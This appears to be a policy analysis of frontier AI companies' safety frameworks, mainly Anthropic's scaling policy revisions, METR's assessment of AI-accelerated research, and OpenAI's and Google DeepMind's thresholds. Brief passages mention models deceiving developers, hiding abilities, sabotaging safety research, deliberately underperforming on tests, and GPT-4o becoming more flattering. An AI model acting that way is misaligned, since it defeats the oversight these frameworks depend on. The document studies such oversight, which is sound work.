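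Two weeks later Anthropic replaced the whole policy. It removed the AI R&D-4 threshold, kept only a higher one for automating research, and dropped its commitments to write the case and to pause. As late as May 2025, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) had described itself as a public commitment not to train or deploy catastrophically dangerous models without adequate safeguards. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) turned the most demanding safeguards into recommendations for the whole industry, which the company said it could not commit to following alone.

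Announcing the new version, Anthropic (2026) gave three main reasons.

1. Its tests could not settle whether a model had crossed a threshold. Claude passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so Anthropic could not show that the risk was low, but the tests did not prove that it was high either. Laboratory trials took so long that more powerful models were available by the time they finished.
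2. Governments had done less than it hoped, and American politics had turned towards competitiveness and growth.
3. One company might be unable to meet the higher standards. A report from the research organisation RAND described security against the most capable states as "currently not possible".

The last two reasons stem from a collective action problem. If Anthropic paused while less careful companies carried on, those companies would set the pace of development and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research on the most advanced models. Anthropic also now thought it too rigid to list the exact safeguards future models would need, and preferred to ask developers for a strong argument that their models were safe.

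Karnofsky's account of the pressure inside Anthropic is unusually direct evidence of how people behave near a threshold that brings burdensome requirements. The company's leaders thought there was a reasonable chance of crossing the next thresholds within two years, and he saw no plausible way to meet the requirements in that time without drastically slowing development, perhaps for years. He felt "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems to lack relevant capabilities". He doesn't think the company made unreasonable decisions, but he wanted to remove the pressure.

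But the pressure arose both because crossing a threshold was very costly and because Anthropic, which would bear the cost, also judged whether Claude had crossed one. Anthropic dealt with the cost by dropping its commitment to pause. It could instead have asked an outside body to make the judgment, which would have protected its staff from the temptation Karnofsky describes. This would not have solved the problem of competitors, and a suitable body may not have existed, but it would have kept the assessment of how dangerous a model is separate from the decision about what Anthropic could afford to do about it.

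Version 3.0 is a mixed case by the four signs. Anthropic had learned since 2023 that its tests were weaker than it had hoped, but being less able to rule out danger is not evidence that the danger is smaller. Careless competitors were not a new consideration, since the original policy had rejected them as an excuse except in an emergency. Anthropic also had a large stake in the outcome, and the central change loosened the rule.

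The timing looks bad given the difficulty over Opus 4.6, but Karnofsky had been pushing for the change since February 2025, so he didn't devise it in response to that model. He argues that waiting until the last possible moment would have sent a worse message to other companies, and he is probably right. Announcing a weaker commitment before reaching the threshold is better than changing the threshold eight days before a launch, as Anthropic had done with the security standard.

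### What version 3 puts in its place

Anthropic now publishes a *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, a list of goals for security, safeguards, policy and the behaviour of its models. One goal is to find more weaknesses in its own safeguards than the hundreds of outside participants in its bug bounty programme do. Anthropic grades its own progress and does not treat the goals as firm commitments, but says it will try to avoid weakening a goal merely because it can't meet it. By April 2026 it had met two goals by launching a set of ambitious security research projects and completing an internal report on data retention, but neither step yet shows that its safeguards have improved.

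Anthropic also publishes a *Risk Report* every three to six months on the dangers of its models and whether their benefits justify them. The reports cover models used only inside the company if they pose significantly greater risks of certain kinds than those already reported. This is an improvement, because a model can do harm before it goes on sale. The chief executive and the official responsible for the policy approve each report. If the case for going ahead relies heavily on other companies creating similar risks anyway, the board and the trust must approve it too.

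Outside experts must review a report only if it covers a model that has crossed the remaining research threshold and the public version leaves out information needed to judge the risk. The reviewers can't have a financial interest in Anthropic, and they publish their findings. Karnofsky accepts that the requirement should ideally start earlier. He is cautious because nobody has much experience with such reviews, and Anthropic would find it hard to answer an unfair one without revealing secrets. The company has been running trial reviews in the meantime.

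Anthropic also made three promises that depend on its competitors. In the table, a "highly capable" model is one that has crossed the research threshold.

| Situation | Anthropic's promise |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has a highly capable model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close | Delay until it can strongly argue that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
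| Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, now or soon, can argue strongly that it has contained the risk | Match or exceed their overall risk reduction, delaying if necessary |
| Anthropic has strong evidence that a competitor has a significantly better safeguard that it could adopt at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying |

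None of these promises requires Anthropic to delay when the race is close and at least one competitor is careless, though it can still choose to pause. That is the situation Anthropic says it wants to prepare for, and the one in which it would be most tempted to cut corners.

As Williams and Freund explain, Anthropic used to start with strong safeguards, which it could lower if competitors did not match them, but now starts with weaker ones, which it will raise if competitors raise theirs or if it has a clear lead. This matters because companies know little about each other's unreleased models. When Anthropic can't tell what its competitors are doing, the default now favours carrying on rather than caution. Karnofsky himself thinks these promises have little effect either way, partly because the evidence they depend on is hard to get.

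Some of the old policy remains. Anthropic promises to keep its ASL-3 protections or better ones, whatever other companies do. But the current version has no equivalent of Anthropic's 2023 promise to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause. Anthropic could have kept that promise with little difficulty, and it would have made a voluntary pause easier to choose.

### Revisions since February 2026

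In a revision on 2 April, Anthropic clarified that it remained free to pause even where the policy did not require it. The revision also slightly loosened the commitment on internal review of Risk Reports. In version 3.0 Anthropic had promised feedback from "separate internal reviewers", but it now promises only to solicit comprehensive internal feedback. Anthropic described the revision as mostly a clarification.

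The revision of 29 April tightened oversight. The Long-Term Benefit Trust can now request an outside review of any Risk Report, although the review may be private. The trust must also approve the reviewers, whereas version 3.0 required Anthropic only to consult it about them. Anthropic must brief the trust regularly. Judging by its direction, the revision looks like learning, because it gives someone other than the company's managers a way to question their judgment. The trust still can't order a pause under the policy, and the board only has to consult it before changing the rules.

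In May Anthropic rewrote its threshold for new kinds of chemical and biological weapons. The February wording covered models that could significantly help skilled teams cause damage far beyond that of COVID-19. A model must now be able to substitute for one of the world's few leading specialists, but the weapon need only threaten harm comparable to the pandemic's. The first change makes the threshold harder to reach and the second makes it easier, so the net effect is unclear. Anthropic said it wanted to track the threat more closely, but it cited no finding. Outsiders can't tell whether any model in training at the time would have crossed one version and not the other. Anthropic could answer this by testing its current models against both wordings whenever it changes a threshold, much as banks run the old and new versions of a model on the same loans.

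The July revision narrowed access to complete Risk Reports from all staff with ordinary clearance to at least 200 people, because some of the information was highly sensitive and the company was growing. Other staff with clearance get a version with minimal cuts. Anthropic also committed to disclosing every cut it makes in the public version. Neither change was tied to a particular launch. Two hundred readers are probably still enough for somebody to notice a misleading report.

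### Whether the pause was a promise

Karnofsky says that a voluntary pause was never a core goal of responsible scaling policies, and that Anthropic could always revise its own. He hoped the policies would push companies to build safeguards and give governments something to copy. But he accepts that it was easy to think Anthropic had made commitments it couldn't later change, and that the company was responsible for that impression.

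The impression had a good basis. In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a document for the British government, Anthropic called its commitment to pause perhaps the most notable aspect of the policy and said it was adopting the policy unilaterally. In the comments on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Oliver Habryka, a longstanding critic, recalls employees telling him more than a dozen times that the policy tied Anthropic to the mast. Another commenter says that people chose careers based on the promise. Karnofsky replies that he has seen few specific examples of who promised what.

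The blogger thezvi collects further reactions in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee who supports the new version, concedes that the company's early text and many employees' statements made the commitments sound much firmer than they turned out to be, and he calls this poor judgment. Habryka thinks the old policy was unworkable and that Anthropic was right to abandon it, but he objects to a company making a promise it could not keep, benefiting from the trust this earned, and then expecting no penalty for breaking it.

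The disagreement is therefore mostly about how outsiders should treat the next loosening of the policy. Karnofsky wants people to judge each revision on its merits, without a strong presumption against it, because companies that fear criticism will keep bad rules. thezvi answers that anger at broken commitments was the enforcement mechanism. Both effects are real, but the second seems more important when only reputation enforces a policy. A company can still make honest corrections under a presumption against loosening if it offers new evidence about the risk, an outside judge or a long period of notice.

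Williams and Freund disliked version 3 at first but came to see it more favourably. They had already thought Anthropic unlikely to pause, and they prefer an open admission to a commitment the company would not honour. If Anthropic had left the commitment in place and relied on the exception for competitors, it would have had a reason to argue that its own contribution to the risk was small even when it was not. They also value the new reports. Their main worries are that Anthropic is now more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, and that other companies will copy the weaker commitments without the added openness. They suggest promises that would burden Anthropic little and that it could still make alone, such as minimum staffing for its safety goals and board approval before it deploys models above a certain level of ability. They also argue that if only collective action can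 solve the problem, Anthropic should campaign harder for regulation.

Chris Painter of METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, likes the new reports but worries about losing the clear thresholds. Danger could now rise gradually without any single moment setting off an alarm. Regular reports help only if somebody compares them over time and is willing to act on a trend.

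thezvi also quotes stronger reactions on both sides. The AI researcher known as davidad thinks voluntary slowdowns made sense in 2024, when they might have led to a multilateral agreement, but that racing is now the right move. The journalist Garrison Lovely calls self-regulation a farce and says Anthropic could easily have foreseen that it would not keep its promises. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned about the dangers of AI, can recall only one exception to a pattern of AI companies abandoning burdensome safety promises when it is time to keep them. The ASL-3 safeguards are at least a partial counterexample, because Anthropic promised them in 2023 and built them, although it narrowed the security standard first.

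## Anthropic's automated research threshold and its 2026 share offering

On 10 November 2026, nine days before its shares began trading, Anthropic told prospective investors that it had met the one research threshold left in its safety policy. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic had concluded, in a safety document dated one day earlier, that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold. In August the company had told the public that its research was not yet fast enough to meet it. An outside evaluator studied the same question, but Anthropic removed much of the evidence from the account before publication.

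### Twice the pace

Anthropic would meet the threshold if it had a model that could replace its own researchers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress became twice as fast as before, plausibly because of AI. The events of 2026 concern the second condition.

Gains in AI multiply, so doubling the pace squares the yearly gain. The policy's example starts from a ninefold gain in a year. At twice the pace, two years of gains happen in one, so the yearly gain becomes $9 \times 9$, or 81-fold. More generally, if the pace rises by a factor of $k$, a ninefold yearly gain becomes $9^k$-fold.

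The threshold first appeared in version 3.0 of the policy, in February, and Anthropic reworded it in version 3.1 in April and version 3.4 in July. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) paraphrases the July wording as a two-part test. Anthropic must observe or expect overall progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research. The speed-up must also plausibly come from AI automating the research, rather than from more computing power or other inputs.

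The July version settles an awkward case. Suppose AI doubles the pace while everything else, such as the supply of chips, slows down enough to halve it. The year's gain is then

$$9^{2 \times \frac{1}{2}} = 9,$$

which is the same as before, so Anthropic has not met the threshold. Without AI the gain would have been only threefold.

*Anthropic警示：AI递归自我改进近在眼前* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, reports that Anthropic told investors its models might improve faster than it could develop, check and deploy safeguards for them. On that reasoning, the observed pace is the right thing to count, because if models improve no faster than before, the people building safeguards have as much time as before. A company can also roughly measure its actual pace, but can only guess what the pace would have been without AI.

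The slowdown may not last, however. If the chip shortage ends the following year, the gain jumps from ninefold to 81-fold without any model having become better at research. Anthropic would then meet the threshold only when the chips arrive, a year after the AI responsible started work. That is late for what the testing organisation METR calls an early warning threshold. The words "or expect" partly solve this problem, since a company that knows the chips are coming should expect the jump, but they also make the trigger depend on the company's own forecast.

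### The August risk report

Anthropic had trouble measuring any of this. METR (2026) reviewed the argument in Anthropic's February Risk Report that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR agreed with the conclusion but not with the reasoning. Anthropic had relied on a small survey of how its staff used the model, and had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR also pointed out that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research a great deal before automating all of it. Six months after that review, Anthropic declared the threshold met because of its pace of progress, not because it had a model that could replace its researchers.

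Anthropic published its second Risk Report on 14 August. The commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that the company still rated the risk from automated research as "low", but with noticeably less conviction. Anthropic's best tests of research tasks had saturated, meaning that models already scored too high for the tests to measure much further improvement. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), Claude was by then writing a "large majority" of the code that Anthropic merged into its production systems. The company said AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast.

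METR also read a private version of the report, which was less definite. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that Anthropic's central estimate in that version was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but called it "plausible" that the true figure was above two. METR calculated from numbers in the private report that one of the leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

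METR was surely right about that. In the policy's example, an acceleration of 1.97 turns a ninefold gain into a 76-fold one, while an acceleration at the threshold turns it into an 81-fold one. Nobody can measure AI progress finely enough to tell those apart, so a company with an estimate of 1.97 does not know whether it has crossed the threshold. Under the burden of proof in Anthropic's policy from October 2024 until February 2026, such an estimate would almost certainly have counted as a crossing.

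METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, agreed with Anthropic that the company's mid-July models posed little risk of catastrophe. The evaluators thought it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold by then, although most of them leaned against it. Anthropic also thought the question could go either way, but had admitted this only in private.

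### Eleven weeks inside the company

On the same day, METR published a larger study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff spent eleven weeks at the company, from 12 August to 29 October. They interviewed about fifteen employees and examined data on test scores, computing power, staffing and the use of AI. METR took no payment but had free use of Anthropic's models, mostly for analysing the data. The evaluators saw scores for unreleased models but, as Brinsa notes, neither asked for nor received access to the models.

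Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. A figure closer to 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised them. The public part of the evidence comes from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. The last column below converts METR's figures using the policy's ninefold example.

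| Analysis of the index | Pace compared with before | A ninefold yearly gain becomes |
|---|---|---|
| Main analysis | 1.9 times | 65-fold |
| Lowest result from other methods | 1.1 times | 11-fold |
| Highest result from other methods | 2.9 times | 585-fold |
| Including other developers' models | 1.4 times | 22-fold |

The main estimate has a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, but that interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of method. METR thought most of the alternative methods fitted the data about equally well. It offered two explanations for the lower figure across all developers. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its later progress, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

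The choice of baseline alone could determine whether the threshold is met. METR compared the current pace with the pace over about nineteen months, and Anthropic went through a fairly slow stretch before late 2025. The July policy, in Cotra's paraphrase, uses the *fastest* sustained rate from before AI contributed much. Suppose, for illustration, that the index rose by an average of 10 points a year in the earlier period, rose by 12 a year in its best sustained stretch, and now rises by 19. The acceleration is 1.9 by the first comparison and about 1.6 by the second. "Twice as fast" therefore means little until someone sets the actual baseline.

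The other half of the test is whether AI is the cause. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the acceleration. METR thought other factors had probably played a large part in late 2025, but tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. If the pace has doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, AI alone would have raised it to 1.8 times the old rate. Under the July wording, at least as Cotra tells it, the test is whether overall progress has doubled and whether AI is plausibly the reason, so 80% seems enough. It would fall short if AI had to double the pace by itself. The July wording makes the threshold harder to meet when other inputs slow down, but it may have made it easier to meet in 2026.

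Cotra is a colleague of the evaluators at METR but did not work on the assessment or see the redacted material. She thinks Anthropic had already crossed the threshold, and she estimates how much more research labour a doubling of the pace of progress implies. Progress comes partly from more computing power and partly from better methods. If each used to supply half, and only methods have sped up, methods have to improve three times as fast to double the total. If methods used to supply two-thirds, 2.5 times is enough. Improving methods takes both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. In a simple model that weights the two equally, tripling the output with the same computing power takes nine times the labour. Cotra then allows for ideas becoming harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, and arrives at roughly ten times the labour, with a lot of uncertainty.

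In informal emoji polls, Anthropic's staff said that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. This matches Cotra's figure, but METR treated the polls as very loose evidence. A researcher who feels 12 times faster may also still spend most of the week waiting for a training run.

Readers have to take much of this on trust. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions removed confidential information that could help other developers go faster. Sam McCandlish, the co-founder responsible for the scaling policy, acknowledged that they made METR's work harder to check.

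Still, METR kept control of its conclusions and could disclose where the redactions mattered. A smaller review in October had worse terms. According to Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Anthropic could have vetoed its publication, although it redacted nothing.

### The prospectus and its amendments

Anthropic was preparing to sell shares for most of this time. Anthropic (2026) announced on 1 June that it had confidentially submitted a draft prospectus to the SEC, so it was already planning the offering when it reworded the threshold in July. It filed the public version, *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (Anthropic, 2026), on 26 October.

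ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026) reports that the risks in the prospectus included an "existential risk to humanity". The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thought Anthropic was still playing down the danger. His *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) identifies "closing the loop", or using AI to build better AI, as the core of the business plan. By his account, Anthropic told investors that it would lose to its rivals if it did not manage this. In the prospectus, Anthropic presents faster AI-driven research to shareholders as the way to win, although its safety policy treats such research as a danger to watch for.

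A week later, on 2 November, Anthropic filed its first amendment, which, according to IT之家, added a passage on automated research to the risk section. Anthropic now said it "may imminently meet" the threshold, based on internal measurements and its expectations for its next models. It had determined that no current model met the threshold, but it was still evaluating the data. It also admitted that it had previously failed to notice large increases in its own pace promptly, and that this could happen again. The admission is serious because the whole arrangement relies on the company noticing such increases.

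METR published its two documents on 5 November. The Mythos 5.2 system card, published on 9 November, concluded that the model did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". On 10 November Anthropic filed a second amendment stating it had determined that the company had met the threshold. Zinner quotes Anthropic's reason as "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress", rather than anything it had observed in current models.

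Zinner points out that both statements can be true, since one is about a single model and the other is about where the company's research is heading. A forecast is also a good trigger for an early warning, arguably the best kind, because waiting for a full year of doubled progress would delay the warning until two years' worth of new abilities had arrived. But outsiders can check a forecast only later, and this one is based on models that nobody outside the company has used.

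Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 17 November, offered 825 million shares at an expected price of $70 to $78. The next day the company set the price at $83, which valued it at $1.5 trillion, according to AP's *Anthropic prices its IPO at $83 per share* (2026). Trading began on the Nasdaq on 19 November. CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) reports that the offering raised $81.3 billion, the most ever for an IPO and more than the $75 billion SpaceX raised in June.

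### What meeting the threshold requires

Meeting the threshold does not require Anthropic to stop or slow down. Under the policy, outside experts must review a Risk Report on models at this level if the public version has significant redactions. The company's own plans for such models also take effect, but they are much weaker than the safeguards it recommends for the whole industry, which it does not promise to adopt alone. Since Anthropic based its determination on models it does not have yet, it could perhaps argue that the review requirement applies only once it has them. It could remove this doubt by announcing that outside experts will review the next Risk Report regardless.

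The promises that depend on competitors now matter too, including Anthropic's promise to delay if it has clear evidence that no competitor is close. Anthropic justified the redactions by saying that the details could speed up other developers, so it evidently thinks it knows things they don't, but that is much weaker than clear evidence that no competitor is close. Tom's Hardware reported in June that Anthropic would slow down or pause only if its leading rivals verifiably did the same, and Mowshowitz found the same position in the prospectus.

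Stopping alone would also be extremely expensive. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the company had revenue of $17.0 billion in the third quarter and had committed to spend $895.4 billion on computing power. At that quarter's rate, the commitments equal about 13 years of revenue. The burden will be smaller if revenue keeps growing fast, but a long pause would put that growth in doubt.

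The new shareholders cannot easily change the policy. The Long-Term Benefit Trust generally elects a majority of the directors, and a special share gives the seven founders 50.1% of the votes on most other matters. As a public benefit corporation, Anthropic must also balance shareholders' financial interests against its stated purpose of developing AI responsibly. Investors can still influence the company without a vote, through its share price and its need for more money.

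On 2 November Anthropic said it was considering a change to the policy to ensure that people stay in control of developing its most advanced models. It said it did not intend to let Claude design new models entirely by itself, without meaningful human oversight, even if that became possible. A firm commitment of this kind would pass one of the harder tests of a good revision, because it would tighten the policy even though the company has an interest in loosening it. Its value would depend largely on what Anthropic counted as meaningful oversight, which the company should define before a model is able to work without it.

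### Why Anthropic announced it when it did

Securities law may explain why Anthropic became more candid. American law makes a company liable to investors for material misstatements and omissions in its registration statement, even innocent ones. A reasonable investor would probably want to know that the company expects its research to double in speed, so its lawyers had good reason to want that disclosed. Readers of Anthropic's August report could not sue over investment losses, and the company told them less than it had written in the private version.

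But liability alone does not explain the timing, because the same law applied to the prospectus of 26 October, when Anthropic had known for more than two months that the acceleration might already be above two. After that date, METR was about to publish, and then published, its own estimate of about two. Courts have sometimes found it misleading for a company to present something that has already happened as a mere possibility, so a public estimate from an outside evaluator made "may imminently meet" harder to defend in a prospectus. Legal risk combined with that estimate is therefore a better explanation.

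The offering could also have affected the announcement in a less creditable way, by tempting Anthropic to claim that its systems had dangerous abilities. Karnofsky described the opposite pressure under the old policy, which was to declare that they lacked them. By November the admission had few drawbacks for Anthropic, and it might even have helped to sell shares, since a company that says its AI is doubling the speed of its research is also telling investors that it is winning. IT之家 notes that sceptics would regard the warning as advertising.

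The share price does not settle this. Anthropic gave its range of $70 to $78 a week after the disclosure, so the final price of $83 shows only that the news did not deter investors, and they may not have paid extra because of it. The August report also counts against the advertising theory. If Anthropic had wanted to boast, it could have published the private wording while its draft prospectus was with the SEC, but it chose the more modest version. The opposite suspicion, that Anthropic delayed the announcement to keep the offering simple, fits the August report better but does not explain why it made the disclosure eight days before setting the price.

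The remaining explanation is that the evidence changed, which it did to some extent. Anthropic had newer models by November, and METR thought that the scores of unreleased ones made a lasting change in the trend more plausible than a single jump. But the estimate barely moved, from 1.97 to "about twice", and nobody could have learned much about a yearly rate of progress in the eight days between the two amendments. Anthropic may have finished the evaluation it had described as unfinished on 2 November. Even so, the final step looks more like a decision about how to classify evidence it already had than a discovery.

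This episode gives reasonable support to Karnofsky's argument that crossing a threshold should have milder consequences for the company. Nine months after Anthropic removed the requirement to pause, it declared a threshold met on a forecast, without waiting for proof. It is hard to imagine it doing so if the declaration had stopped its next training run. But the milder consequences that made this honesty easier also meant that the declaration changed little about what the company does next.

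Some of the missing record may appear soon, because the SEC normally publishes its correspondence with a company some weeks after it finishes reviewing an offering. The letters would show whether SEC staff had asked about the threshold. They would not show whether Anthropic had crossed it by July, or how much of the acceleration AI caused, because both depend on evidence that Anthropic redacted. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) treats METR's conclusions as confirming what had been obvious, but anyone who doubts them cannot check them. Anthropic's commercial reason for secrecy should weaken as newer methods replace the ones it is protecting, so the company could commit now to publishing the redacted passages after a fixed period, perhaps a year, with METR holding the full text in the meantime.

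## OpenAI, Google DeepMind and California's law on published safety frameworks

OpenAI and Google DeepMind, like Anthropic, write their own safety thresholds and judge for themselves whether a model has crossed one. Since January 2026, a California law, SB 53, has required large AI developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. They can still rewrite the framework, but they may now be fined for breaking a promise that is in force.

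### From compute intervals to judgment

Both companies first set numerical thresholds for retesting their models. In the trial version of its Preparedness Framework, published in December 2023, OpenAI (2023) planned new tests whenever effective compute more than doubled. In its first Frontier Safety Framework, from May 2024, Google DeepMind aimed to test after every sixfold rise in effective compute and after every three months of fine-tuning. If effective compute grows tenfold in a year, it would cross a twofold threshold about every three and a half months and a sixfold threshold about every nine. The gap suggests that nobody knew how much a model could change before it needed retesting.

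Both companies dropped their numbers in 2025. In February, Google DeepMind switched to testing its most powerful models regularly, along with any model that showed an exceptional jump in ability. The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), published two months later, applies to any new or updated deployment that has "a plausible chance of reaching ..." and whose risks the company's existing safeguards report doesn't address. None of the twelve entries in its change log mentions the compute interval.

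OpenAI had a good reason to drop the compute trigger. Training models to reason was producing new abilities with less extra training than before, so compute had become a worse guide to what a model could do. The EU's one-third compute rule has the same weakness. But outsiders could have checked a compute trigger against training records, whereas they can't check what OpenAI finds plausible.

The framework gives four examples of what it covers:

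- every frontier model that OpenAI plans to release
- agents that substantially advance the state of the art, including important ones used only inside the company
- significant changes in how people can use an existing model, such as letting customers fine-tune it
- incremental updates with "unexpectedly significant increases in capability"

The last example is circular, because a company usually discovers an unexpected increase in capability by testing for it. The example probably also would not have covered the update to GPT-4o later that month, which made the model more flattering but not more capable.

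The Safety Advisory Group, made up of OpenAI staff, reviews the test results and, in unclear cases, decides whether the framework applies. OpenAI sets a score in advance for each automated test, and a model that reaches it may have crossed a threshold. The group can then declare the threshold crossed or ask for a deeper study. It advises the chief executive or a delegate, who appoints the group's members, makes the final decision and can act without the group's advice. A board committee can review that decision, and the board can reverse it.

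The Financial Times reported that OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team in July 2026. OpenAI disputes this and says the team still exists, according to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026).

OpenAI tracks three kinds of ability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Each has two thresholds, *High* and *Critical*. A model that reaches *High* makes existing routes to severe harm significantly easier, and OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before releasing it. A model that reaches *Critical* creates a new kind of threat, and OpenAI must "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards good enough for that level.

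Google DeepMind calls its equivalent thresholds *critical capability levels*. Rijo (2026), in *Google raises security to level 2+ for 3 types of dangerous AI*, reports that in September 2026 it added lower *tracked* levels for weapons of mass destruction and for misalignment (a model pursuing goals its developers did not intend), and raised its security level for three types of dangerous capability. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), published the next month, assesses the model's weapons-related abilities against both sets of levels. It also covers outside testing and whether the model recognised tests and deliberately did badly on them.

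Google kept its critical levels, and the tracked levels are a sensible addition because reaching one leaves time to prepare for the critical level above it. They also fit Karnofsky's argument for thresholds with milder consequences.

### If a rival releases first

OpenAI's April 2025 revision allows the company to lower its own requirements in an area of capability if another developer releases a system with High or Critical capability in that area without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm what the rival has done. It must also judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and acknowledge the change publicly. Its safeguards must remain more protective than the rival's, and it must share information to back this up.

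Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause, including from Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, which works on threats from advanced AI. The usual objection is that the clause could start a race to the bottom. Suppose OpenAI's safeguards stop 95% of attempts to misuse a model, and a rival releases an equally capable model that stops only 60%. The clause could let OpenAI weaken its safeguards until they stop only 61%. OpenAI might be right that this adds little risk, since attackers can already use the rival's model. But if every developer had the same clause, they could all end up just above 60%. No single company could then reduce the risk much by improving its own safeguards, because attackers could use the other companies' models.

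OpenAI argues that a dangerous model elsewhere limits how much good its own safeguards can do, and that keeping them stronger than the rival's is meant to prevent a race to weaken safeguards. Safeguards also block some legitimate work. The requirement to stay ahead stops OpenAI from falling below the least careful developer, and the public acknowledgment would draw criticism. Still, OpenAI itself judges whether the overall risk has risen. Anthropic's current promises at least include raising its safeguards under some conditions when competitors do better.

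A less noticed passage, which may matter more, covers how the Safety Advisory Group decides whether the safeguards for an ordinary release are sufficient. One factor is the "baseline risk from other deployments", including other companies' models and their safeguards. The clause's conditions don't apply here, so OpenAI could accept weaker safeguards because a rival's are weak, without formally adjusting its requirements or telling anybody. The simplest fix would be to apply the same conditions whenever a competitor's model affects the decision.

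OpenAI's public posts about Astra, the most dangerous model it had assessed by September 2026, do not invoke the clause.

### GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro

OpenAI released GPT-4.1 on 14 April 2025 and published no system card for it. Its new framework was dated the next day. Particle.news' *OpenAI Updates Safety Framework to Allow Adjustments Based on Competitor Actions* reported that critics saw the missing card as a retreat from openness. OpenAI replied that GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model, so it did not need a separate card.

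OpenAI may have been right about the danger, since a model no more capable than one it has already tested is unlikely to pose a new catastrophic risk. But the framework doesn't define "frontier model" and gives only two examples, o1 and o3. Whether GPT-4.1 was a significant change also depends on which model it is compared with. It might add nothing new compared with the strongest model OpenAI had, but a customer switching from GPT-4o would be getting a substantially different system. A short report explaining which earlier assessment covered GPT-4.1, and why, would have taken little work and addressed most of the criticism.

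Google's dispute was about timing. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available to the public in March 2025 and published a model card, its equivalent of a system card, about three weeks later. The company said that the release was experimental, that it had already tested the model for safety, and that it would publish documentation when the model was generally available. This position has some merit, because a company learns from early users and may change the model before the full launch.

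However, the public could use or misuse the model just as easily under the experimental label, which reflects Google's plans for the product more than how many people can use it. EU providers of high-risk systems face a similar temptation to call a deployment a test. Requiring documentation once a model is open to the public, whatever its label, would remove that temptation. Google could still run a small trial with selected users first.

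OpenAI's practice has improved since then. Its *Safety* page for October 2026 lists a safety document for an update to the models GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, and an addendum to the Astra system card for GPT-6.1 Terra. Addenda suit incremental updates because they make the baseline explicit and describe only what has changed.

### GPT-5.3-Codex and one ambiguous clause

In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software and the first it treated as High in cybersecurity. The framework requires safeguards against misalignment when the company uses such models internally on a large scale. Those safeguards are meant to catch a model that deceives its developers, hides its abilities or sabotages safety research.

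The Midas Project, a watchdog group, complained that OpenAI did not appear to have put these safeguards in place, and that this broke California's new law. Nolan (2026) reports both sides in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*. OpenAI said it was confident that it had complied. It argued that a model needed the extra safeguards only if it combined High cyber ability with *long-range autonomy*, the ability to work for long periods without human direction, and that GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown such autonomy. It conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified the intended meaning in the model's safety report.

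The framework supports the critics more than it supports OpenAI. The words "in conjunction with" appear in the cybersecurity entry, but only in the column that describes the risk. The column that lists the safeguards requires protection against misalignment without mentioning autonomy. But a separate table lists a misalignment report as a possible response to long-range autonomy, which suggests that the drafters had the combination in mind.

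An appendix to the framework points to a better reading. It lists several claims a developer can make to show that a model is safe from misalignment, including that the model lacks the autonomy to cause severe harm by itself. On this reading, the requirement still applies to a model without that autonomy, but OpenAI can meet it by showing that the autonomy is missing, so the burden of proof is on OpenAI. OpenAI admitted that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy and relied on substitute tests, confirmed by the judgment of its own experts. Such evidence might justify a limited release, but it is a weak reason to treat the requirement as if it did not apply. The Midas Project also pointed out that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had already topped benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously.

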